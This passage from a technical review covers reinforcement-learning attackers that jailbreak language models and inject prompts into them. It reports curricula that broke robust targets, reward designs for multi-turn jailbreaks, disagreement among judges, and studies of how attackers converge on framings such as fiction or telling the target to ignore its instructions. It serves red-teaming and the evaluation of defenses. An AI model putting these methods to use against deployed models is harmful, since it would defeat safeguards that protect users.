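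Resampling keeps empty groups out of the update, but it doesn't make successes more frequent. In the worked example, an attacker that succeeds on 1% of its tries has to draw about seven groups of 16 to get one that contains a success. At one success in 20,000 tries, it needs about 1,250 groups, and a batch of 96 useful groups takes 1.9 million tries. If every try fails, the batch never fills, so the first update never happens.

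*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that resampling also biases training toward problems of medium difficulty, because it discards the hardest ones most often. The paper's method gives hard problems more tries, which makes a rare success more likely, but training still can't start unless one occurs within the budget.

### A curriculum of targets

PISmith was designed for targets on which attacks rarely succeed. Three of its developers later tested it in *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which trained attackers directly against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra. Each attacker had ten tries at each of the 560 cases in the AgentDyn benchmark. PISmith and RL-Hammer both scored 0% against both models.

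GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, which may help explain these results. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI used attacks from early versions of GPT-Red in training as far back as GPT-5.2.

PISmith's changes can't create a reward signal when every attack fails, because multiplying an advantage of zero by five gives zero. The entropy bonus still changes the attacker, but without a successful attack, the rewards don't indicate which changes help. One way to provide a signal is graded feedback, such as the comparisons between attempts that Chen and colleagues use.

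Yin and colleagues used a curriculum, training the attacker against a series of increasingly robust targets. Each stage starts with the attacker from the previous one, and the algorithm and training tasks stay the same. The current attacker must already succeed occasionally against the next target.

| Training targets, in order | Tested on | Success, 1 try | Success, 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | 0% | 0% |
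| GPT-4o mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5 nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5 nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Terra | Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

Training on an easier target first was not enough by itself. The attacker earned almost no reward on Luna after training on GPT-4o mini, and almost none on Terra after training on GPT-5 nano.

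The three-stage attacker also had more training than the others, which could account for some of its lead. A separate measurement supports the explanation based on rewards. Before the Terra stage, the researchers gave two attackers ten tries at each of the 180 training tasks. The attacker trained only on GPT-5 nano failed all 1,800 times. The attacker that had also trained on Luna succeeded in 1.9% of its tries and solved 6.1% of the tasks at least once.

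Given those two percentages, the successes must have been concentrated on about 11 tasks, where the attacker succeeded roughly three times in ten. If every task had a 1.9% chance of success on each try, ten tries would have broken more of the tasks, about 17%. At a rate of three in ten, nearly every group of 16 tries at one of those 11 tasks would contain both successes and failures. Training against Terra could therefore begin with strong signals on a few tasks, even though almost all the others gave none.

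Every stage of the curriculum is a full training run. A stage with 180 tasks would take 27,000 attempts at the 150 attempts per training case that PISmith used earlier. The 1,800-attempt test can prevent a wasted run with one-fifteenth as many attempts. The researchers still couldn't afford to train against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the family, although the finished attacker already succeeded on 7.3% of test cases against it within ten attempts.

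### When success carries over to a harder target

Ranking targets by robustness doesn't reliably show which ones will prepare an attacker for the next target. In tests by Wen and colleagues, an attacker trained only on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 43% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a related model, but never against GPT-4o. Success didn't always carry over between models from the same developer either, since an attacker that reached a 92% success rate on GPT-5 mini had a 0% success rate on GPT-5.

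A target's robustness depends on the attack. An attacker trained against GPT-4o succeeded 98% of the time on that model and 0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while one trained against Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 83% of the time on that model and 2% on GPT-4o. Neither model was simply harder to attack than the other. Attacks transfer when two targets share a weakness, and one that works on an old model may fail on newer models because developers have since trained them to reject it.

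The most direct evidence is therefore the current attacker's success rate on the next target. But Wen and colleagues saw transfer appear midway through training and later disappear, so a finished attacker's score can understate how much training on an easier target helps. They also reached a 72% success rate on GPT-5 by training on it together with GPT-5 mini and Llama, even though the attacker trained without GPT-5 had scored zero on it.

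An attacker that has learned to break one robust target may not need a new curriculum for others. Yin and colleagues tested their Terra-trained attacker on six models it had never trained against. The share of cases it broke within ten tries ranged from 22% on Gemini 3.6 Flash to 95% on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The untrained attacker had scored 0.2% on Muse Spark 1.2 and zero on the other five. Further training against Muse Spark 1.2 raised the Terra-trained attacker's success on that model from 35.5% to 82.3%. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found that a capable starting attacker also helps in co-training, because it keeps the rewards from being almost all zero.

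### How to read a failed attacker

Researchers often use an attacker's failure as evidence that a defense works. For example, *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that RL-Hammer, after 20 passes through its training data, broke an undefended model but not the defended version. The defended model may be robust, but the attacker could also have failed because it received no reward to learn from.

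The success rate during training can help distinguish the two. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used RL-Hammer to test a defense that limits how much attention a model pays to untrusted text. The attacker that was trained directly against the defended GPT-OSS-20B succeeded on only 3% of the test goals. In training, it had succeeded 98.4% of the time on the easy target but only 3.2% on the defended one. With a defended Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 100% and 0.0%, so the attacker could learn nothing more from the easy target and had no successes to learn from on the defended one.

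An attacker trained against a different defense, SecAlign, reached 10% on the defended GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 3% for the attacker trained directly on it. Shilov and colleagues suspect that sparse rewards held back the directly trained attacker. The 3% result alone would therefore have understated the defense's weakness. The defense may still be strong, since the best attacker reached 85% against SecAlign on the same model.

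A score of zero is specific to a combination of attacker, target, benchmark and training budget. Shilov and colleagues reached 36% against GPT-5.6-Luna with RL-Hammer, the same method that scored 0% against Luna in the curriculum study. They paired Luna with a different easy target and used InjecAgent, where an attack succeeds if the target's first action calls the attacker's chosen tool. The curriculum study used AgentDyn, which has longer, more open-ended tasks.

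More test attempts can't remove this ambiguity. The attacker that Yin and colleagues trained directly against Terra failed in all 5,600 test attempts. If the attempts were independent, its average success rate would be below about 0.05% with 95% confidence, but that bound applies only to that attacker. Another attacker, which started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and used the same algorithm but trained on two easier targets first, succeeded in 18% of its attempts.

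## Graded rewards and multi-turn conversations

A yes-or-no reward gives the same zero to an attempt that nearly worked and to one that never came close. A graded reward can score them differently, so a group of failed attempts can still provide a training signal. The signal helps only if higher-scoring failures are closer to success.

### Testing the parts of an attacker separately

*A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) varied the parts of one jailbreaking system one at a time. The system's attacker is a small network that chooses among five kinds of edit, such as shortening or rephrasing, and a separate helper model applies the chosen edit to a prompt template. Each episode has a fixed number of edits. The main experiments used 20 harmful requests, four open target models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and five random seeds.

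Both rewards compare the target's answer with a reference answer from Vicuna, an older open model. The graded ("dense") reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two answers. The yes-or-no ("sparse") reward requires a similarity above 0.7 and no common refusal phrase in the target's answer. The success rates below are the shares of answers that met both conditions.

| Target | Unmodified requests | Yes-or-no reward | Graded reward |
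|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.3% | 63.1% | 46.4% |
| Tiny Aya | 38.8% | 59.2% | 49.4% |

The graded reward had mixed results in Mohammedalamen and colleagues' experiments, although they conclude that dense rewards and longer episodes are the main drivers of success. It did about 4 points better on the two Llama models, but the 95% confidence intervals for the two rewards overlap there. It did 17 points worse on Qwen3 and 10 points worse on Tiny Aya, and the intervals for those models don't overlap.

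The best evidence for graded rewards comes from a harder test, in which safety classifiers screened both the prompts and the answers. The graded reward did better than the yes-or-no reward with every combination of target and classifier in that test. The researchers think graded feedback helps when successes are rare, but can mislead the attacker when they are common enough to learn from directly. The yes-or-no reward also had an advantage in the main comparison, because it trained the attacker on the exact standard used to measure success.

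Longer episodes helped only against the Llama models. Against Qwen3, episodes of 5 edits worked better than episodes of up to 50, and against Tiny Aya the length made almost no difference. Doubling the number of edits the attacker could choose from lowered success, probably because it had more to explore in the same training time. Training on 20 requests worked better than on 5 or on all 520 in the AdvBench list. Replacing PPO with DDQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each possible edit, changed little.

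### Ranking failures by comparison

Similarity to a reference answer is little use for prompt injection, where success means that the target takes one specific action. Chen and colleagues get graded feedback by comparing attempts with each other. Another model, usually GPT-4o mini, reads each new attempt alongside the best one so far, reasons about which is more likely to work, and answers 1 or 0. The comparison score is the probability it gives to the new attempt being better. The full reward is

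R = 0.7 · success + 0.3 · utility + γ · comparison

where success and utility are each 0 or 1, and utility records whether the target also completed its user's original task. The weight γ starts at 0.8 and falls in steps to 0.1 halfway through a budget of 260 queries for each pair of user task and injected task.

Chen and colleagues tested what the comparisons contribute by removing the comparisons, the GRPO training, or both. The table gives success rates on a set of banking tasks with that budget.

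| Version | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Without comparisons | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Without GRPO training | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Without either | 90.5% | 17.4% |

The comparisons added almost 12 points on GPT-5 nano, where successes were rare, and less than 3 on GPT-4.1 nano, where successes were common, as expected of a remedy for sparse rewards. Without GRPO training, the comparisons added only 2 points on GPT-5 nano, so most of their benefit came from what the attacker learned from them.

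The comparing model sees the two attacks but not the target's responses, so its score is a guess about what would work. Early in training, this score can outweigh the actual results. With γ at 0.8, a failed attempt that leaves the user's task intact and gets a comparison score of 0.9 receives a reward of 1.02, while a successful attempt that disrupts the task and gets a comparison score of 0.2 receives only 0.86. Once γ has fallen to 0.1, the rewards are 0.39 and 0.72, so the successful attempt correctly ranks higher.

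The "best so far" is the attempt with the highest total reward, even if that attempt failed. In the published algorithm, it keeps the score it originally earned. Once γ has dropped to 0.5, a failed attempt can earn at most 0.8, so it can't replace an earlier failure that earned 1.02. If later attempts all look clearly better than this old reference, their comparison scores all approach 1 and no longer separate them.

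### Dividing credit among messages

Conversations make rewards sparse in another way. An attacker may send five messages and succeed only with the last. If the reward depends only on the final answer, ordinary GRPO gives every message in the conversation the same advantage. Training then reinforces a clumsy second message because the fifth one worked, and penalizes a good opening in a conversation that later failed.

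*SEMA* (early 2026) simplifies the problem by having the attacker write all its messages in advance, without seeing the target's replies. It argues that reacting to each reply gives the attacker too many possibilities to explore. The reward discourages drift away from the original request. However, the attacker can't change course when the target refuses.

Xiong and colleagues kept an attacker that responds to the target's answers and added two rewards for each message. One is the harmfulness of the target's answer, or zero if the target refuses. The other is the similarity between the answer and the original request, which counts for more later in the conversation. A message's advantage is the conversation's overall advantage plus a tenth of the normalized message rewards from that point on.

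An experiment on 50 recorded conversations with Llama 3.1 8B supports the treatment of refusals. The researchers inserted an extra message at the start or in the middle of each conversation, then replayed the conversation. Moderately harmful messages raised the final harmfulness score, while extremely harmful ones lowered it well below its original level.

The benefit during training depended heavily on the target. These are average success rates over three lists of requests, with three tries at each request:

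| Target | Final answer only | With message rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.2% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.1% | 92.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.4% | 77.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 89.0% | 94.3% |

Gemma accounts for almost two-thirds of the total gain. The final-answer reward worked worst on this target, which fits the idea that finer feedback helps most when success is rare. On Gemma, the harmfulness reward alone raised success to 75.5% and the similarity reward alone to 70.4%. The researchers tested the two rewards separately only on this target, so their relative effects may differ on the others.

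Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, changed how GRPO assigns the credit. A judge scores the target's answer at every turn, and each message competes with the messages at the same turn of other conversations about the same request:

Aᵢ,ₜ = (Rᵢ,ₜ − mean(Rₜ)) / std(Rₜ)

Here Rᵢ,ₜ is the sum of the scores in conversation i from turn t to the end, so a message gets no credit for scores from earlier turns. The mean and standard deviation are calculated across the whole group at that turn.

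Suppose a group has two conversations of two turns each. The first scores 1 and then 0, and the second scores 0 and then 1. Their totals are equal, so if each conversation got a single advantage, it would be zero and the attacker would learn nothing. With separate credit for each message, the opening messages still get zero, but the closing message gets −1 in the first conversation and 1 in the second. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the closing messages follow different openings, and one opening may have made a high score harder to reach.

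The method averaged 98.3% success across four targets and three lists, with three conversations of up to five turns for each request. *SEMA* reached 86.6%, and Xiong and colleagues' attacker reached 86.2%. However, Park and colleagues used a newer attacker model with 4 billion parameters, while the other two used an older one with 3 billion, so the margin can't be credited to the new rule alone.

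The attacker also made little use of long conversations. On Llama 3.1 8B, its training target, the first success came on average at turn 1.43, so at least 57% of the requests it broke must have been broken by the opening message. The objective encourages this by adding up the scores of all five answers. An attack that works immediately and keeps working earns up to five times as much as one that works only at the end. A fast attacker is useful to a developer, but its results are little evidence of whether the rule can reward preparation over several turns.

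### Separating strategy from wording

Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides a long task between two decision-makers. *There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) uses this approach for its attacker. A high-level model reads the conversation and chooses a guide for the next message, such as a persona or a type of follow-up question, and a low-level model writes the message. The high-level model learns to estimate how much harm a guide will lead to over the rest of the conversation, so it can favor a guide whose effect comes several turns later.

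The reward at each turn is the harmfulness of the target's answer minus the harmfulness of the attacker's message. The low-level model also gets a reward for following the guide, and it receives credit for individual tokens. The training program calculates this credit by hiding a token and measuring how much the score changes. It also hides pairs of tokens, because either of two words may be enough to make a sentence hostile, and then hiding only one doesn't change the score.

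A later revision of the paper reports success rates on HarmBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B, with up to five turns:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Both levels trained | 75.2% |
| Only the low level trained | 47.0% |
| Only the high level trained | 40.7% |
| No high level at all | 31.2% |
| No training | 2.1% |

Choosing a strategy separately clearly helped, even when the high-level model wasn't trained. However, the 75.2% matches the paper's result for a target that sees only the latest message, so it is weak evidence about multi-turn conversations. When the target saw the full history, success fell to 62.5%. Some other attackers lost more. WildTeaming, for example, fell from 65.0% to 10.3%.

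With 30 turns and the full history, a version that chose its guides from ten fixed templates succeeded on 96.0% of the HarmBench requests, and a version that wrote its own guides succeeded on 95.0%. On this target, having a strategy for each message apparently helped the attacker more than being able to invent one.

### Good scores for bad attacks

Graded scores can reward attempts that look promising but don't work. In one run by Mohammedalamen and colleagues, a flat refusal had a similarity of 0.35 to the reference answer, while a later attempt reached 0.78 and still failed. With a graded reward, an attacker would earn most of the full reward for that failure and could keep producing similar answers.

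This similarity measure is crude. On Llama 3.2 1B, training with the graded reward raised average similarity only from 0.58 to 0.63, while the success rate rose from 13.8% to 36.8%. The researchers also warn that some of Vicuna's reference answers may be refusals, which can inflate the success rates. A high score doesn't establish harm either. In their example of a successful attack, which scored 0.93, the answer about teaching children to use firearms began with local laws, the child's maturity and safety.

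A poorly scaled score can produce a weaker attacker than no score. Xiong and colleagues tried several measures of similarity between the answer and the request. Their attacker averaged 80.6% on Llama 3.1 8B with cosine similarity, but 71.3% with an unnormalized dot product, which also depends on the lengths of the vectors. The dot product result was about 8 points below that of the attacker trained on the final answer alone.

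Adding up scores over a conversation creates another loophole. Five mildly harmful answers that a judge scores at 0.3 each total 1.5, more than the score of 1 for a single complete success. Belaire and colleagues' reward has a different weakness. As long as every answer is harmless, the attacker can raise its reward only by making its own messages less harmful, and the easiest way to do that is to stop attacking.

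Their reward also measures whether an answer is harmful, not whether it fulfills the assigned request, so harmful content on another subject can earn it. The token credit depends on the judge too, because the program assigns it by hiding a word in the message and rescoring the existing answer, without sending the shortened message to the target. This shows which words affect the judge's score, which may not be the words that persuaded the target.

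Judges' scores differ widely even for finished attacks. Xiong and colleagues used four judges to score attacks on Llama 3.1 8B for the same HarmBench requests. ActorAttack and X-Teaming are conversational attackers that don't use reinforcement learning.

| Judge | ActorAttack | X-Teaming | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 59.0% | 77.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 91.5% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
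| GPT-5.1 | 48.5% | 68.5% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 64.0% | 89.0% |

The HarmBench classifier also supplied the training reward for the attacker in the last column. If that attacker had mainly learned to exploit the classifier's errors, its success rate should have dropped sharply when other judges scored its attacks. It stayed above 80% with all of them, so most of its successes appear to be real.

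Qwen3Guard was far more lenient. In a separate check, its strict setting agreed with GPT-4o on only 54% to 70% of answers, compared with 82% to 95% for the HarmBench classifier. Xiong and colleagues suggest that Qwen3Guard detects harmful content without checking whether it answers the request. Park and colleagues nevertheless used Qwen3Guard as the judge in training and the HarmBench classifier in testing, to reduce the risk of reward hacking. Their high test scores show that an attacker trained with a lenient judge can still score well under a stricter one.

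A weak judge can do more damage. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the HarmBench classifier with Llama Guard 3 in training, average success on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 80.6% to 68.5%. With the smaller ShieldGemma 2B, it fell to 36.0%. Part of the drop may be because the original attacker had the advantage of training with the judge used in testing. When Belaire and colleagues switched from Llama Guard 3 to ShieldGemma 2B, success fell much less, from 75.2% to 62.2%.

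## Two 2026 experiments that track how an attacker narrows

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing finished attackers with each other or with their starting models. In November 2026, Chris Tava of Microsoft published two studies that instead follow attackers through training and measure variety after every update. One shows how much variety the attackers lose and when, and the other examines why they lose it.

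### Three co-training runs

Tava tried to reproduce a result from *Learning to Attack and Defend*, which reported that an attacker loses variety when it trains with GRPO alongside its target. Tava used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the attacker, Microsoft's small open model Phi-4-mini-instruct as the target, and the HarmBench classifier as the judge. Each round updated the attacker twice and then the target once. The target's update used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In each pair, the better answer was a short refusal and the worse one was a harmful answer the target had just given. Tava did three runs with different random seeds, each with 12 rounds and therefore 24 attacker updates.

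The attacker earned reward only for success, and its prompt described no strategies. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests outside its training set. Tava scored these attacks against the original, untrained target, so any rise in success came from changes in the attacker.

The measure of variety is attack diversity retention, or ADR. For each request b, let d_b(u) be the average cosine distance between the embeddings of all pairs of valid attacks on that request after u updates. Then

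ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

where the sums run over the requests and d_b(0) is the untrained attacker's average distance. A value of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as they were before training, and 0.75 means that a quarter of the spread has gone. In Run 2, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, which gives an ADR of 0.60.

ADR compares attacks only with other attacks on the same request, so a wide range of subjects can't raise ADR, whereas it did raise Jailbreak-R1's original diversity score. But ADR also can't detect an attacker that uses the same few framings for every request.

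| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| First-try success, before → after | 4% → 73% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 81% |
| Success within eight tries, before → after | 15% → 100% | 23% → 100% | 19% → 100% |
| Average attack length in characters, before → after | 217 → 410 | 222 → 258 | 209 → 431 |

All three attackers became far more successful and lost 36% to 40% of their original spread. Of the 25 requests that allowed a comparison, 22 to 24 had less varied attacks at the end than at the start. Tava counted two attacks as near-duplicates if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was above 0.95. The share of near-duplicates rose from at most 5% to between 13% and 21%, so the collapse was only partial, and most attacks on the same request remained distinguishable.

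### Variety can rise before it falls

ADR did not decline steadily. In Run 1 it reached 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In Run 2 it reached 1.66 after two updates. Run 3 began at 1.01 and then fell.

One explanation, based on the worked example, is that variety grows while a new strategy joins the old ones and shrinks once it has displaced them. But the jumps in Runs 1 and 2 came too early for this to explain them fully. Fictional and hypothetical framings, which later became the most common strategy, made up only about 7% to 8% of the attacks in the first three batches. The first updates may simply have disrupted the attacker's output. Early results also varied widely between runs. The standard deviation of ADR across the three runs was 0.30 over the first two updates and 0.03 over the last four.

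Because of these swings, the result depends on when diversity is measured. Run 1 fell to 0.66 at update 16, recovered to 0.83 at update 18 and then fell again. Tava had decided in advance to count an attacker as less diverse only if its ADR and the whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 while its attacks remained effective. None of the three runs met this criterion after round 4 or round 8, but all three met it after round 12.

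Training ended there, earlier than planned. Tava stopped partly because of the budget, but only after seeing that the intervals for all three runs had dropped below 0.75 at update 22. Stopping at a favorable moment can make a result look more certain than it is. A final set of attacks, drawn after the decision, gave ADRs of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. This check is limited because it used the same attackers and requests, and about half to three-quarters of the texts were identical to those in the preceding measurement. Tava never used the 208 requests reserved for a final test.

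### Changes in strategy

To see what the attackers converged on, Tava had a program label each successful attack with the closest of seven short strategy descriptions. The table gives each strategy's share of the successes, with the three runs combined.

| Strategy | Untrained | First three updates | Last three updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional or hypothetical framing | 0% | 14% | 63% |
| Asking for the content in another format | 65% | 53% | 16% |
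| Telling the target to ignore its instructions | 30% | 17% | 8% |
| A harmless-looking backstory | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| Three other strategies | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Number of successes | 20 | 541 | 5,616 |

The untrained column is only a rough guide because it is based on 20 successes, but the later shift is large. Fictional and hypothetical framing became the leading strategy in every run, which would be unlikely if the leading strategy were determined by chance alone.

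However, the runs ended with different mixes of strategies. After the last update, this framing accounted for 79% of the successes in Run 1 but only 32% in Run 3, where backstories accounted for 30%, format changes for 19% and attempts to override instructions for 17%. Yet Run 3 lost about as much spread as Run 1. An attacker can therefore keep several strategies and still lose variety, because its attacks within each strategy grow more alike.

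A later analysis of the same runs confirmed this. In one run, the attacker spread its attacks more evenly across strategies as training went on, but the average distance between attacks with the same strategy and request fell from 0.208 to 0.130. Counting strategies alone would have made this attacker look more varied.

The strategy labels and ADR come from the same encoder, the model that turns attacks into embeddings, so the labels are not independent evidence. No person checked them, and an attack that combines several techniques gets only one label.

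### How much of the decline comes from longer attacks

Longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings, regardless of content. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10 words and to their first 150 words. With a smaller encoder from the family that Tava used, average cosine similarity rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150 words, a 29% fall in cosine distance.

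The trained attackers wrote longer attacks, so length could explain part of the fall in ADR. Tava therefore sorted pairs of attacks into three length bands and compared trained and untrained attackers within each band. This raised the ADRs at the last check from 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, so length seems to account for about a fifth of the fall.

The correction is incomplete because the longest band has no upper limit. In Runs 1 and 3, at least 92% of the trained attackers' pairs fell into that band from update 11 onward. At the last check, all three corrected intervals stayed below 1 but extended above 0.75, so the corrected figures would fail Tava's own test for reduced diversity.

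A simpler argument is that Run 2 had the lowest ADR even though its attacks grew by only 16%, compared with 89% and 107% in the other two runs.

### Fewer groups with a signal than the formula predicts

As noted in the worked example, fewer groups provided a signal in Tava's runs than the formula predicts: 39% instead of about 50% early in training, and 89% instead of almost 100% at the end.

Two simple mixtures of requests would produce these shares at the success rates Tava measured. Suppose 60 requests in 100 have a 1% chance of success on each try, and the other 40 have a 9% chance. The average is then 4.2%, and 40% of the groups provide a signal. Late in training, if 11 requests in 100 always fail and the other 89 succeed 45% of the time, the average is 40% and 89% of the groups provide a signal. Tava doesn't report success rates for individual requests, so other mixtures are possible,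 including ones where some requests succeed on every try.

Measurements of other attacks show that such differences are common. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) modeled the success rates of individual requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For common jailbreak methods, the fitted curve was often highest near zero, meaning that many requests almost never succeed. From 100 tries per request, the model predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 tries with an average error of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline method.

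The formula works well if one applies it to each request separately and averages the results. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, did this for 215,608 mathematics problems that a model had tried 64 times each. They predicted that 32% of groups of 16 would provide no signal, and found that 30% did when they drew groups from the recorded answers. For about 11% of the problems, all 64 answers were right or all were wrong, so larger groups would have helped little with those.

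For an attacker, the requests that provide no signal include those that resist all its current strategies, where it most needs a new approach.

### A frozen target and a slower attacker

The three runs couldn't show why the attacks narrowed, because the attacker and the target changed together. To separate the possible causes, Tava trained three more attackers from the same starting model and random seed (*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, 2026). One repeated the co-training set-up, one trained against a fixed target, and one used co-training with the attacker's learning rate halved. Tava had planned to compare them after 12 updates, but extended the training to 24 after seeing those results.

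| | Co-training | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First update with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| One-try success after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| One-try success after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker with the frozen target narrowed much sooner. After 12 updates it had lost half its spread, while the co-trained attacker had lost about a tenth. The frozen-target attacker reached its lowest ADR, 0.427, at update 15, then recovered slightly while the co-trained attacker narrowed further. By the end, the two had almost the same spread.

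Faster progress against the frozen target doesn't fully account for the early difference. At similar success rates, when between 40% and 50% of attacks succeeded, ADR averaged 0.93 with co-training and 0.68 with the frozen target. Each average comes from one to four measurements, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The slower attacker kept nearly all its variety for 12 updates, but it also learned much less in that time. At the same level of success as the co-trained attacker, its ADR was lower, at 0.75. Halving the learning rate therefore seems to have delayed narrowing mainly by delaying learning. The slower attacker's ADR stayed close to 0.70 over the last four updates, and longer training might have lowered it further.

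Each version ran only once, and chance differences between runs can be large. The co-trained and frozen-target attackers had identical set-ups until the first target update, yet their ADRs already differed by 0.16 after two attacker updates. The co-trained attacker was also unusually varied at the halfway point, with an ADR of 0.891 after 12 updates, compared with 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 in the three earlier co-training runs. The frozen-target attacker's 0.496 is still clearly lower than the ADRs of those earlier runs, but by 0.20 to 0.26 rather than about 0.40.

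### Six candidate causes

Tava used these runs, together with saved records from the three earlier ones, to test six explanations for the narrowing.

| Candidate cause | How it would narrow the attacks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Target adaptation | The target learns to refuse most attacks, so only a few kinds still work | Not required; target updates delayed narrowing |
| Success edge | Some attacks work better than others, even against a fixed target | Present in every run; source unknown |
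| Reward reinforcement | Updates make successful attacks more probable, so later attacks resemble them | Fits the overall pattern; not tested directly |
| Row cap | Each update uses at most 512 attacks, and the selection may favor some kinds | Ruled out |
| Update size | A few very large updates push the attacker into a narrow range | Ruled out as the main cause; may have given some runs a head start |
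| Measurement | ADR falls because of attack length or the encoder | Length explains part of the fall |

Of the possible causes of narrowing, the row cap was the easiest to dismiss. Between 1,170 and 1,490 attacks in each batch had a nonzero advantage, and a program randomly selected up to 512 of them for training. The selected attacks were 98% to 101% as varied as all the valid attacks on the same requests. In the earlier runs, selection changed each strategy's share by only 1.6 percentage points on average.

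The role of update size is less clear. The frozen-target attacker made the largest jump away from its starting model, at the second update, and was the first to narrow. But the slower attacker lost 30% of its spread without any large jump until late in training, and the frozen-target attacker kept narrowing after its early jumps ended. Large updates may make narrowing happen sooner, but they aren't necessary for it.

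As in the earlier study, correcting for attack length reduced the loss but didn't remove it. After 24 updates, the corrected ADRs were 0.68 with co-training, 0.57 with the frozen target and 0.84 with the lower learning rate. The correction removed about half of the loss with the lower learning rate, but only a tenth with the frozen target.

A second measure, which counts shared three-word sequences, showed no decline. The attacks shared so few of these sequences that the measure started close to its maximum. The openings of the attacks did become more alike, while what followed still varied. In the co-trained run, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of training attacks between updates 7 and 11, and in 83% to 88% over the last four updates.

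The average distance between attacks on different requests also fell, from 0.232 to 0.136 with co-training and to 0.124 with the frozen target, so the attackers were reusing a pattern across requests as well as within them. Tava measured all these distances with one encoder and didn't repeat the measurements with another.

### Why target updates delay narrowing

The attacker facing the frozen target also narrowed, so narrowing doesn't require the target to adapt. *Learning to Attack and Defend* describes a similar outcome against a fixed GPT-4.1, where the trained attacker presented almost every request as part of a thriller or crime novel. The paper also attributes this narrowing to the reward.

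In Tava's runs, target updates delayed the drop below 0.75 by about six attacker updates. Tava found no clear drop in the advantage of attacks resembling recent successes just after each target update. Such a drop would be expected under the natural explanation for the delay, that the target learned to refuse the attacks the attacker had recently used most and so forced it to use others. Each target update was small, with about 12 optimization steps, so more thorough training of the target might have a stronger or different effect.

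### Why the evidence points to the reward

Rewarding success can narrow an attacker's range of attacks if the successful attacks are more alike than the rest and similar attacks keep succeeding. Reinforcing successes wouldn't reduce the range if they were as varied as the other attacks. And if similar attacks didn't keep succeeding, each update could favor a different kind of attack, and the effects might cancel out.

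Tava tested the first condition by comparing the average distance among successful attacks with the average distance among all valid attacks on the same requests. If success were random, the two would be equal on average. In the three earlier runs, successful attacks were closer together in all 72 updates. These 72 comparisons aren't independent, because they come from only three attackers. The early updates matter most, because successes were already more alike before training had narrowed the attacks. In the three new runs, the distance among successful attacks was 70% to 93% of the distance among all valid attacks.

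For the second condition, Tava matched each new attack with the most similar attack on the same request from the previous batch. Over updates 2 to 12, attacks whose match had succeeded were themselves successful more often than those whose match had failed, by 13 to 14 percentage points. The advantage was almost identical in all three runs, including the one with the frozen target. Because the comparison stays within each request, differences in difficulty between requests can't explain the advantage.

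Together, these two facts make it plausible that the self-reinforcing process from the worked example was at work in Tava's runs.

### How a small edge becomes a dominant pattern

GRPO can make an opening dominant even when its success rate is only modestly higher, as the figures for the most common opening illustrate. In the co-trained run, attacks with that opening succeeded 35% of the time between updates 7 and 12, compared with 21% for the rest. If one attack in ten uses the opening and all requests are equally hard, the average success rate is 22.4% and the standard deviation is 0.417. The average advantage is then (0.35 − 0.224) / 0.417, or about 0.30, for attacks with the opening and about −0.03 for the others.

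Later, the opening appeared in about 85% of attacks. Attacks that used it succeeded 62% of the time, and the others succeeded 52% of the time. The overall success rate was 60.5%, close to the opening's own rate, so the average advantage was about 0.03 for attacks with the opening and −0.17 for the others. By then, training barely reinforced the opening and mainly made the other attacks less likely, even though they worked about half the time.

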